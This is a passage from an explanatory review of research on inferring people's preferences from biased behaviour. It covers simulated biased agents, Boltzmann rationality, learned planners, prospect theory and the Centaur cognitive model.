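The theorems describe what an observer could learn in principle, but experiments are needed to show how well actual inference methods do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why nobody can properly test these methods by recruiting people with different biases, watching them make choices, and comparing the values an AI infers with their real ones. Experimenters can't assign a bias to a person, because everyone has a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists haven't discovered yet. They also can't observe a person's true reward function directly. They could ask people what they want, but biases may affect the answers as well as the choices. An experimenter who misjudged those biases would record the wrong reward functions and have no way of noticing.

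Researchers therefore simulate biased people, because they can choose both the bias and the reward function themselves.

### Building a biased agent

Most of these simulations start from *value iteration*, the standard algorithm for planning when the planner knows how the world works. It gives every state s a value V(s), and updates the values repeatedly until they stop changing:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

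Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. A rational agent takes the best action in every state. To build a biased agent, the programmer changes one part of the formula.

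Lowering γ produces *myopia*, or short-sightedness. Suppose an agent can collect a prize worth 1 on its next move or walk to a prize worth 4, which it would reach on its fifth move. With γ at 0.99, the distant prize is worth 4 × 0.99⁴ = 3.84 to the agent now, so it walks. With γ at 0.5, the distant prize is worth only 0.25, so the agent takes the nearer one. The programmer can also produce myopia by stopping the updates early. After four rounds, the distant prize hasn't affected the value of the starting square, so the agent ignores it.

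Chan and colleagues model false optimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescaling, so that a positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are. Suppose a shortcut across ice leads to a prize worth 2 with 80% probability and to a hole worth −10 with 20% probability. The shortcut is worth −0.4 on average, so a rational agent avoids it. An agent with ω = 0.2 puts the risk of falling at about 2%, values the shortcut at 1.73, and takes it.

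### Inferring a bias and a preference together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built agents whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. These agents use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent would rather have $100 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

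A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does. In the simulated town, a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The agents could also have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open.

The observer in this study calculated the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, given the agent's route. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two days out of three and made the detour to the café on the other. The observer calculated a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A method that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

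Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with volunteers' judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. Temptation was a more popular explanation in another experiment, where the volunteers had already seen the agent choose the café twice. The agreement suggests that the method makes inferences about others roughly as people do. But people can misjudge each other, and Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

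### When a bias makes inference easier

Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward function if it knew the agent's bias exactly. They gave agents eight kinds of irrationality, in small random worlds with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the irrationality let the observer infer the reward function more accurately than it could from rational behaviour. The exception was a bias, based on prospect theory, that distorts the perceived size of gains and losses. The researchers had expected rational agents to be the easiest to understand.

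This happens because a rational agent may make the same choices under different rewards. Suppose an agent can take a prize worth 1, 2 or 3, or take nothing. A rational agent always takes the prize, so its choices don't reveal how much the prize is worth. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes the prize 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer who knows β can work out the value from how often the agent takes the prize.

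The same effect appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping to a target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer did no better than a random guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed. The observer then typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

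*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result about people choosing between two options without knowing all the facts. Their preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, even if they don't decide optimally. Everyone makes the same choice when the evidence is conclusive, but in doubtful cases a person's choices show which kind of mistake they would rather risk.

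The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated irrational agents as Boltzmann agents, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, an agent that could see only four steps ahead went for a nearby prize because a larger one was out of its range. The Boltzmann observer inferred that the nearby prize was worth nearly as much as the larger one.

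An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of this damage. The observer usually did better than with the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, such as steep discounting for a fixed planning horizon. This is encouraging for training on simulated agents because it suggests a real person's planner need only resemble one in the training set. But the observer had to choose among only 64 candidate reward functions, so it started with far more information about the agent's possible goals than the observer in Skalse and Abate's worst cases.

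### Fitting the reliability parameter

A simpler option would be to keep the Boltzmann formula and fit β to each person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with agents that crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a reward. They first gave an agent four known reward functions and found the β that best explained its behaviour. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, choices between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot.

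With true Boltzmann agents, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing its true value. Fitting helped most with very noisy agents, because assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. For example, if an agent's choice is 2 units worse than the best available under its true reward function, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most 14% when β is 1, but less than 0.005% when β is 5. An observer who assumes a β of 5 will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after a single such mistake.

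This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that an error in β only rescales the inferred rewards. The proof assumes that the observer has complete information about the agent's behavior and can assign rewards of any size. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had only five pieces of feedback, and all its candidate reward functions had the same overall size. It couldn't correct for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, so it attributed the agent's errors to different preferences.

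Fitting β also helped with some agents that weren't Boltzmann-rational. One such agent was short-sighted and tended to judge an experience by its best moment. Ghosal and colleagues measured the AI's regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. For this agent, regret was 0.37 with β at its default of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the AI was given the agent's biases, although the last two figures are too uncertain to tell apart.

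Fitting β didn't help with optimistic agents, because the β that suited an agent under one reward function didn't suit it under another. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann formula matched the agent's behaviour badly under every reward function sampled. When an agent was extremely short-sighted, however, the formula matched its behaviour well under nearly all of them. A network that checked only whether its model fitted would therefore detect strong optimism but not extreme short-sightedness.

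Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person steered a dot across the tiles at six moves a second, and the dot kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. The participants also compared pairs of finished routes, with no time limit. Fitting β improved the inferences from their steering (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearer when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes.

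The study avoided the ground-truth problem by giving participants their goal, with the points for each colour shown on screen. It therefore shows that fitting β can allow for slips under time pressure, but it doesn't test whether the method can find out what someone values. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes they can "incept" a reward function into a person's head, which may be difficult outside a simple game.

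### Learning the whole planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to train a neural network to learn an agent's planner from its behaviour, without specifying in advance which biases to look for. Aiyen's predictor would have to do much the same.

The experiments used simulated agents with five different biases. Two agents were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident agent overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended and took short routes past danger, while an underconfident agent underestimated that chance and took long detours. A myopic agent could see only nearby rewards. A sixth agent was unbiased, and each of the six had a second version with Boltzmann noise. All twelve moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

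The learner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network that approximates value iteration and can adjust its calculations to fit data. Once it has learned how an agent plans, it can infer the agent's rewards by adjusting its estimate of them until the behaviour it predicts matches the observed behaviour. No amount of behaviour can determine both the planner and the rewards without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two algorithms with different assumptions, though both assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks.

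- The *with-rewards* algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
- The *without-rewards* algorithm assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent in 7,000 tasks. It then adjusted its planner and its guesses about the rewards together to fit the biased agent's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

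For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to assume that every agent was optimal, or that every agent was Boltzmann-rational. They scored each method by the true reward an AI would obtain by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the scores they report for individual agents.

| Method | Five biased agents without noise | Five biased agents with noise | All twelve agents |
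|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal agent | 86.4% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann agent | 74.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Learns planner, with rewards | 86.5% | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Learns planner, without rewards | 86.6% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no bias assumed | 95.3% | 56.0% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat assuming either perfect or Boltzmann rationality on average, but mostly because it avoided wrong assumptions about noise. On biased agents without noise, neither algorithm did noticeably better than assuming perfect rationality. Shah and colleagues suggest that the task was forgiving, because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, however badly it planned the journey, and the AI can then go there and stay. On biased agents with noise, the without-rewards algorithm was only about one point ahead of the Boltzmann assumption.

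The with-rewards algorithm scored nine points higher overall than the Boltzmann assumption, mainly because of the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored about 99% on these agents, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77% on the naive one and 75% on the sophisticated one. This is the study's best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias, but the algorithm needed known rewards, which a simulation can supply in any quantity.

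The network's approximate planning lowered its score. When Shah and colleagues used an exact planner instead, the score for the unbiased, noise-free agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, though they expected better networks to reduce the loss. Their conclusion holds for agents without noise, but for noisy biased agents the exact planner scored far below either learning algorithm because it relies on the assumption that behaviour is nearly optimal.

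Another result bears directly on Cannell's argument that an agent able to predict others will learn their values as a by-product. Shah and colleagues ran the without-rewards algorithm but skipped its initial training on optimal agents. This version predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves when the walls were rearranged, compared with 64% for the full version. But an AI acting on the rewards it inferred obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward.

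### Learning from a population of agents

Shah and colleagues' network learned one agent's planner at a time. A predictor trained on many simulated users would need to model a new agent from a few examples, as ToMnet does in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). One part of ToMnet's network summarises an agent's past behaviour, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current task, and a third combines these summaries to predict the agent's next action.

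ToMnet trained on several "species" of artificial agent. Some moved at random, some planned by value iteration, and others had learned to act through reinforcement learning and could see only part of their surroundings. ToMnet could infer the planning agents' goals from a few examples. It also learned to predict that an agent would act on a false belief if it hadn't seen a change in the world.

The most relevant experiment used the random agents. In one species, each agent nearly always made its own favourite move, while agents in another spread their choices more evenly among the five possible moves. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer would put the probability of another step left at about 96% for the predictable species, but only 25% for the more random one. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on one species and tested it on another, its errors followed those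 of an ideal observer who assumed the agent came from the training species. A version trained on a mixture of species learned to infer which one an agent belonged to.

ToMnet had learned a model of the agents from its training population and applied it to agents the model didn't fit. Training on a mixture of species solved the problem for the species in that mixture. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) gives a more favourable assessment, saying that ToMnet generalises well to new species but needs a great deal of data. However, those species were all artificial, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

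A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a version called ToMnet-N predicted agents accurately in a false-belief test. But about 10% of its training data was false-belief scenarios, and the replication attributes the network's success mainly to recognising familiar patterns. If that is right, good results on test agents that resemble the training agents reveal little about how well the network would predict a person's behaviour.

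### Limiting the size of mistakes instead of their type

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer reward functions from the behaviour of several imperfect people without modelling their biases or assuming what kinds of mistakes they make. Their method needs an upper limit on how much reward each person loses by acting badly, and it keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit.

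Suppose the observer assumes that the reluctant smoker's choices lose him at most 0.5 per evening on average. Since he smokes on 80% of evenings, smoking could be worth from −0.625 to +2.5 to him. This range includes both the true value of −0.61 and the contented smoker's +1.39, so the observer correctly remains unsure whether he would be better off quitting. With a limit of 0.1, the range would be −0.125 to +0.5, which excludes the true value.

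Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can only narrow the set of possible reward functions. If the people's behaviour is varied enough, the set can become accurate even when none of them acts well. They also construct cases in which their method's error can be made arbitrarily small, while a Boltzmann-style method with a preset β for each person still has a large error. They tested their method in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model, where it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

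The method removes the need for a list of biases, but someone still has to know how badly each person might be acting, which is hard without knowing what the person wants. It also assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, which may be reasonable for several operators steering the same robot but is much less reasonable for several people's values.

### Biases from the experimenter's own list

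The simulated agents in these experiments have only the biases their programmers chose to give them. Shah and colleagues modelled their myopic, naive and sophisticated agents on earlier work by Evans and colleagues, and Ghosal and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' method of building biases. The studies therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of separately designed studies would.

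Programmers also tend to choose biases that are easy to program. Shah and colleagues mention the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. It depends so much on context that they found no obvious way to put it into a grid world, so they used general overconfidence and underconfidence instead. They also admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which conflicts with the assumption that an agent always plans the same way.

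The learner may also have an unfair advantage. Shah and colleagues' agents planned by altered forms of value iteration, and the network that learned to model them was designed to perform value iteration. If people plan in some other way, they might be much harder for the same network to learn.

Success in these experiments shows that a method can transfer from some simulations to others. Failure is more informative, since a method that infers the wrong goals for a short-sighted agent on a small grid is unlikely to do better with a short-sighted person. A stricter test would have one team build the agents and another team infer their goals without knowing which biases to expect. But the agents would still have only biases that someone knew how to program. Researchers need data on human choices to find out how closely those biases resemble human ones.

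## How people choose: laboratory data and models of irrationality

Designers who want simulated users with human biases can draw on existing research. Psychologists and economists have recorded people's choices for decades, usually by offering them gambles or delayed payments, and have summarised the results in formulas. A programmer could combine such a formula with a set of goals to generate a simulated user's decisions. Whether practice on these users would help an AI with real people depends on how well the formula fits people's choices, and on whether it separates what people want from the mistakes they make.

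### Prospect theory and a refused bet

Suppose someone offers a woman a bet on a coin toss. She wins $110 if it lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails, so she would gain $5 on average. She refuses the bet, as many people would.

*Expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under risk, gives every outcome a utility and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes both parts of this calculation. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they already have, and they distort its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a refined version to the choices of 25 graduate students. With the median values of its parameters, the value of gaining or losing x dollars is:

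v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A second formula turns a probability p into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The formula exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, so a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%. The students' median price for a 1% chance of winning $200 was $10, five times its average payoff. For a 99% chance, it was $188, which is $10 less than the average payoff.

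The coin toss works out as follows:

- The gain is worth 110^0.88 = 62.6 and has a weight of 0.421, which makes 26.3.
- The loss is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5 and has a weight of 0.454, which makes −58.8.
- The whole bet is worth 26.3 − 58.8 = −32.5, so she refuses it.

With these parameters, she would require a prize of about $274 to risk $100. The students' median answer was $202, so the median parameters don't exactly reproduce it.

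An observer who assumes that she is rational will misread her refusal. He might model her choices with the Boltzmann formula and assume that her reward is proportional to money. If she refuses the bet eight times out of ten, the best fit gives money a negative value, and he will conclude that she wants to lose money.

A more careful observer might suppose that she values each extra dollar less as she gets richer. This explains the refusal only if that value falls very quickly. Suppose she would refuse the bet however rich she was, and the observer models her preferences with the exponential utility function that economists often use. He must then conclude that she would also refuse a coin toss that could lose her $800, even if the prize were a billion dollars. (The economist Matthew Rabin made an argument of this kind in 2000.) An AI that managed her savings on this basis would avoid almost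 every investment.

Sometimes no utility function fits people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first choice, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to an option that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second choice was identical except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30 points, and 77% preferred the riskier option. Within each choice, both options paid the same below 30 points, so under any utility function that payoff shouldn't have affected which one a manager preferred. But 53% of the managers chose the safe option first and the risky one second.

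Prospect theory can account for these choices, but its formulas apply only once a person has a reference point, and people's reference points can shift. In one problem, students needed an extra $62 in possible winnings to accept a possible loss that was $30 larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome, so that none was a loss, the students needed only an extra $29. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory explained how people frame a choice. The designer of a virtual world would therefore have to decide what its simulated users count as a loss in each situation.

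The right amount of loss aversion is also uncertain. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists later estimates, including 1.31 from a review of 17 studies of gambles and 1.49 to 1.73 from a review of consumers' brand choices. The estimate from a larger 2024 review falls between these and the original 2.25. With loss aversion at 1.31 and the other parameters unchanged, the woman would take the bet for a prize of $148.

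### Impatience and the cost of thinking

Delays cause similar problems for an observer. Economists usually assume *exponential discounting*, under which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Two alternative models better fit how people change their minds. The table shows how each model discounts a reward d days away, and what each could imply about someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

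| Model | Multiplier for a reward d days away | Parameters that fit the choice | Value today of $1 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | g^d | g below 0.909 | less than a billionth of a dollar |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kd) | k = 0.15 | about $18,000 |
| Present-biased | 1 today, b × g^d later | b = 0.9, g = 1 | $900,000 |

The reluctant smoker is a present-biased agent with b = 0.5. All three people in the table make the same choice today, but an AI planning their retirement would treat them very differently. Choices with longer delays would distinguish them if the observer considers all three models.

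*Resource rationality* takes another approach. It treats people's errors as the best use of limited time, memory and attention. A resource-rational person uses the decision strategy h that maximises:

E(reward from using h) − cost of using h

If checking the timetables would save the commuter three minutes on average but takes four, she does better to follow her habit, even though it often puts her on the slower route. The Boltzmann formula is a special case of this tradeoff between the benefit of a better choice and the effort of making it. If the effort a strategy takes is proportional to its KL divergence from choosing at random, the best strategy is exactly Boltzmann choice, and β is higher when precision takes less effort.

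This approach could help with a weakness of the experiments on artificial agents, which included only biases that their programmers thought of. A designer could instead limit an agent's memory or thinking time, let it learn the best strategy within those limits, and see what errors emerge. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) draws on ideas from psychology, including resource rationality, for models that robots can use forwards to predict choices and in reverse to infer goals.

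Nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes. A commuter who always takes the bus may like buses, or may find it tedious to look up the alternatives. An observer who can assume any amount of effort can make any behaviour look rational, which brings back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Resource rationality limits what the observer can conclude only if psychologists can measure that effort separately.

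### Simulated choices first, human choices second

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on choices generated by a psychological theory, then tuned them on people's actual choices. The participants in Aiyen's discussion suggested a similar approach, adding a modest amount of human data to a simulation.

The theory BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) compares two gambles by their average payoffs, then adjusts the comparison for four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether the result is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret. In a 2015 contest to predict people's choices between gambles, a slightly altered version of BEAST won, and no model based on prospect theory reached the top ten.

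Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new gambling problems and had BEAST predict how often people would choose each option. A network learned to reproduce these predictions, and then trained on the contest's 60 problems with human answers. On 30 new problems, its predictions of how many people would choose an option were typically off by about 7 percentage points. BEAST alone was off by about 10, and an ordinary network without the simulated choices by about 27. (These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.)

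They then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and varied how much of the rest they used for training. With 1% of the training data, the typical error was about 13 points for a network that had first learned from BEAST and 20 points for one that had not. With 4%, or roughly 400 problems, the network that had first learned from BEAST did slightly better than a random forest trained on all 10,400. The random forest was the best alternative to neural networks that they tried.

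The advantage of training first on simulated choices shrank as the human data increased. With all the training data, the two networks had nearly identical mean squared errors, 0.00945 and 0.00947. The simulated choices gave the network a head start and made training faster, but it learned almost nothing from them that it couldn't also learn from enough human data. It still needed human choices to correct whatever BEAST gets wrong about people.

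BEAST summarises decades of experiments on people, so the result is good evidence that designers can reuse old human data through a simulation. It doesn't show that a simulation built without such data would give a similar head start. The result also concerns a narrow kind of behaviour. Gambles with stated payoffs vary along a dozen known dimensions, so they are more like the robot hand's friction and weight than like most human decisions.

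### Why one formula is not enough

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 gambling problems to find out what a good theory of choice must contain. They built each theory into a neural network as a restriction. The network for expected utility, for example, could learn any relationship between money and utility, but had to multiply each utility by its true probability and add the results. If removing a restriction made the network better at predicting new choices, the restriction was wrong.

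| What the model allows | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Any utility function, true probabilities | 81.4% |
| Any value function and any weighting of probabilities, as in prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Anything, including effects of one gamble on the other | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two value functions and two probability weightings | 84.2% |

With enough data, the learned versions of expected utility and prospect theory beat the formulas that researchers wrote by hand. The 1992 version of prospect theory did better than the original on small datasets, which may explain its popularity, but slightly worse on the full dataset. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory, and BEAST fell behind the unrestricted network as the data increased. People exaggerated small probabilities much less than studies based on prospect theory usually find, partly because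 those studies used a narrower range of problems.

Predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble, especially on its payoffs. Someone may treat a possible loss of $20 as serious when the alternative is safe, but as minor when the alternative could lose them much more. A simulated user that assigns a fixed value to each option, as in the usual Boltzmann model, can't behave this way.

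Peterson and colleagues captured most of this effect with the mixture in the last row of the table. It combines two value functions, one that shows loss aversion and one that treats gains and losses alike, with two probability weightings, one that exaggerates small probabilities and one that leaves them nearly unchanged. A small network takes both gambles as input and sets how the value functions and weightings are blended. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this calculation and uses a small, fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble.

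If this is right, people have no single level of loss aversion, even when the same people are tested in the same experiment. A designer who set loss aversion at 2.25 throughout a virtual world would produce simulated users who are too cautious in some situations, and an AI that practised on them would misinterpret real people in those situations. The mixture is a better starting point, though Peterson and colleagues found it by studying gambles, and their data don't show how it would extend to friendships or careers.

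### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

A model that covered many kinds of decision would be more useful for simulating people. Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to build one in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into ordinary English to make a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include gambling, memory, learning to classify objects, and planning, and the dataset includes the choices13k gambles.

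They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next response from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far. They called the resulting model Centaur. The training adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's.

Binz and colleagues scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised psychological models, such as prospect theory for gambles.

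| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A model that gave each person's actual response a probability of 64% would score 0.44, while one that gave it 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. It also beat Llama in five of six further tests on unfamiliar experiments, which included moral decisions and economic games. In the sixth, a long sequential task, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

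A simulated user must generate its own choices, and errors can build up when each choice affects the next. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur complete three experiments on its own. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored in a similar way. In a planning task, its simulated players differed in how far ahead they planned, much as real participants do. In a social game, Centaur predicted the moves of human opponents with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. People in the original study also predicted other people better than the artificial agent.

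The comparison with the specialised models was somewhat uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted each of those models with one set of parameters for all participants, so the models couldn't adjust to individuals, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt. When they made Centaur predict each response separately, in choices13k and in an experiment on delayed rewards, it only matched the specialised models. This suggests that, in these two experiments, much of Centaur's advantage came from the participant's recent behaviour.

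### Criticisms of Centaur

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur for shortcuts on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or deleted everything except the participant's sequence of responses. Centaur predicted people less well in all three conditions than with the original text, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions and with the misleading order, and on two when given only the responses. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already reported that Centaur predicted well with crucial information removed.

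Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as how often a person repeats the previous answer. The test with only the responses supports this well. The misleading instruction is weaker evidence, because the prompt also contained a record of someone who hadn't followed it, and a good model would predict that this person would keep ignoring it. Liu and Ding say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

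Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and that prompts could make it give reaction times of one millisecond, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic constraints of human cognition and has not been tested severely enough. This matters for value inference because many human mistakes come from those constraints, such as forgetting why one wanted to quit smoking, which a simulated user with perfect recall would never do.

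Other critics question what accurate prediction proves. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same responses through entirely different processes. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could model data that didn't come from people. Designers of training agents could accept a model with the wrong inner workings if it behaved correctly in every situation they needed, but they will need it in situations where nobody has human data to check it against.

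In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated Centaur as a synthetic participant, testing the behaviour it generates as well as its predictions. As the title indicates, they don't think it is ready for that role.

Binz has defended a more limited use, in which researchers try out experiments and theories on Centaur before testing them on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) put this into practice. AI agents designed experiments, ran each one on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and wrote theories to explain the answers. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents hadn't used, and concluded that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. This is the most direct evidence that something learned from simulated people can transfer to real ones. But Centaur had already been trained on ten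 million human choices, and the theories had to predict what people would choose, which is easier to check than what they value.

### Average choices and individual people

An AI that serves one person needs to know that person's values, but much of this research predicts how groups choose. Bourgin and colleagues' networks estimate the share of people who choose each option. If 60% choose option A, each person might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. In the first case, everyone weakly prefers A. In the second, an AI that gave everyone A would be wrong about 40% of them.

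Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their mixture model to individual participants. The adjusted model's mean squared error on those participants' other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best hand-written version of prospect theory. Both errors are large, equivalent to mispredicting how often a person chose an option by roughly 25 percentage points.

Some of this is inconsistency within the person. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to price six of the gambles again in a second session several days later. The correlation between the two sets of prices averaged 0.55, so one session's prices accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the other's. A student may have made mistakes, changed her mind, or had no settled price until the experimenters asked for one. Boltzmann noise can produce similar scatter, but only around a fixed preference.

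All 25 students mostly avoided risk when a gain was likely and took risks when a loss was likely. When the gain or loss was unlikely, 22 of them did the opposite, taking risks over gains and avoiding them over losses. But students who were especially cautious about likely gains tended to take slightly more risks than others over likely losses, and their caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people have no general trait of risk aversion. A designer therefore can't produce realistic variety by giving each simulated user a single number for caution.

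The available data also cover only some kinds of people. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were all students from Berkeley and Stanford. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is heavily biased towards rich, educated Western populations, and that it leaves out information such as age, personality and income that would help a model learn how individuals differ.

### Predicting choices without identifying values

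An AI with a perfect model of the woman's choices could predict that she would refuse the coin toss, but it couldn't tell from the model alone whether to refuse the bet on her behalf. If losing $100 really would hurt her more than twice as much as winning $100 would please her, loss aversion is part of her reward function and the AI should refuse. If she would regret her caution once she thought about her total wealth, loss aversion is a fault in her planner and the AI should accept. Prospect theory fits both cases. Distorting probabilities looks more like a mistake, but a lottery player may be buying the pleasure of hoping to win.

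Anyone who builds a simulated user from prospect theory has to decide before training whether to label loss aversion an error or a value. The label determines whether the AI learns to overrule loss aversion or respect it. Laboratory data can make the user's behaviour more realistic without making this label more accurate. Shah and colleagues found that their network could predict an agent's moves better and still infer almost useless rewards.

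Centaur makes the problem harder because it has no recorded reward function. A designer could write a goal into its instructions, but Liu and Ding's results raise doubts about how closely it follows them. Participants in many Psych-101 experiments were also told to earn points, so the data show much more about how people pursue a goal they have been given than about which goals they would choose.

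One of Binz and colleagues' examples suggests a way to combine realistic behaviour with known goals. Participants had to choose the better of two products using ratings from four experts who differed in reliability. An AI model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted much less well than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In some of these, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that blended the two strategies fitted as well as Centaur and was simple enough to write as a formula.

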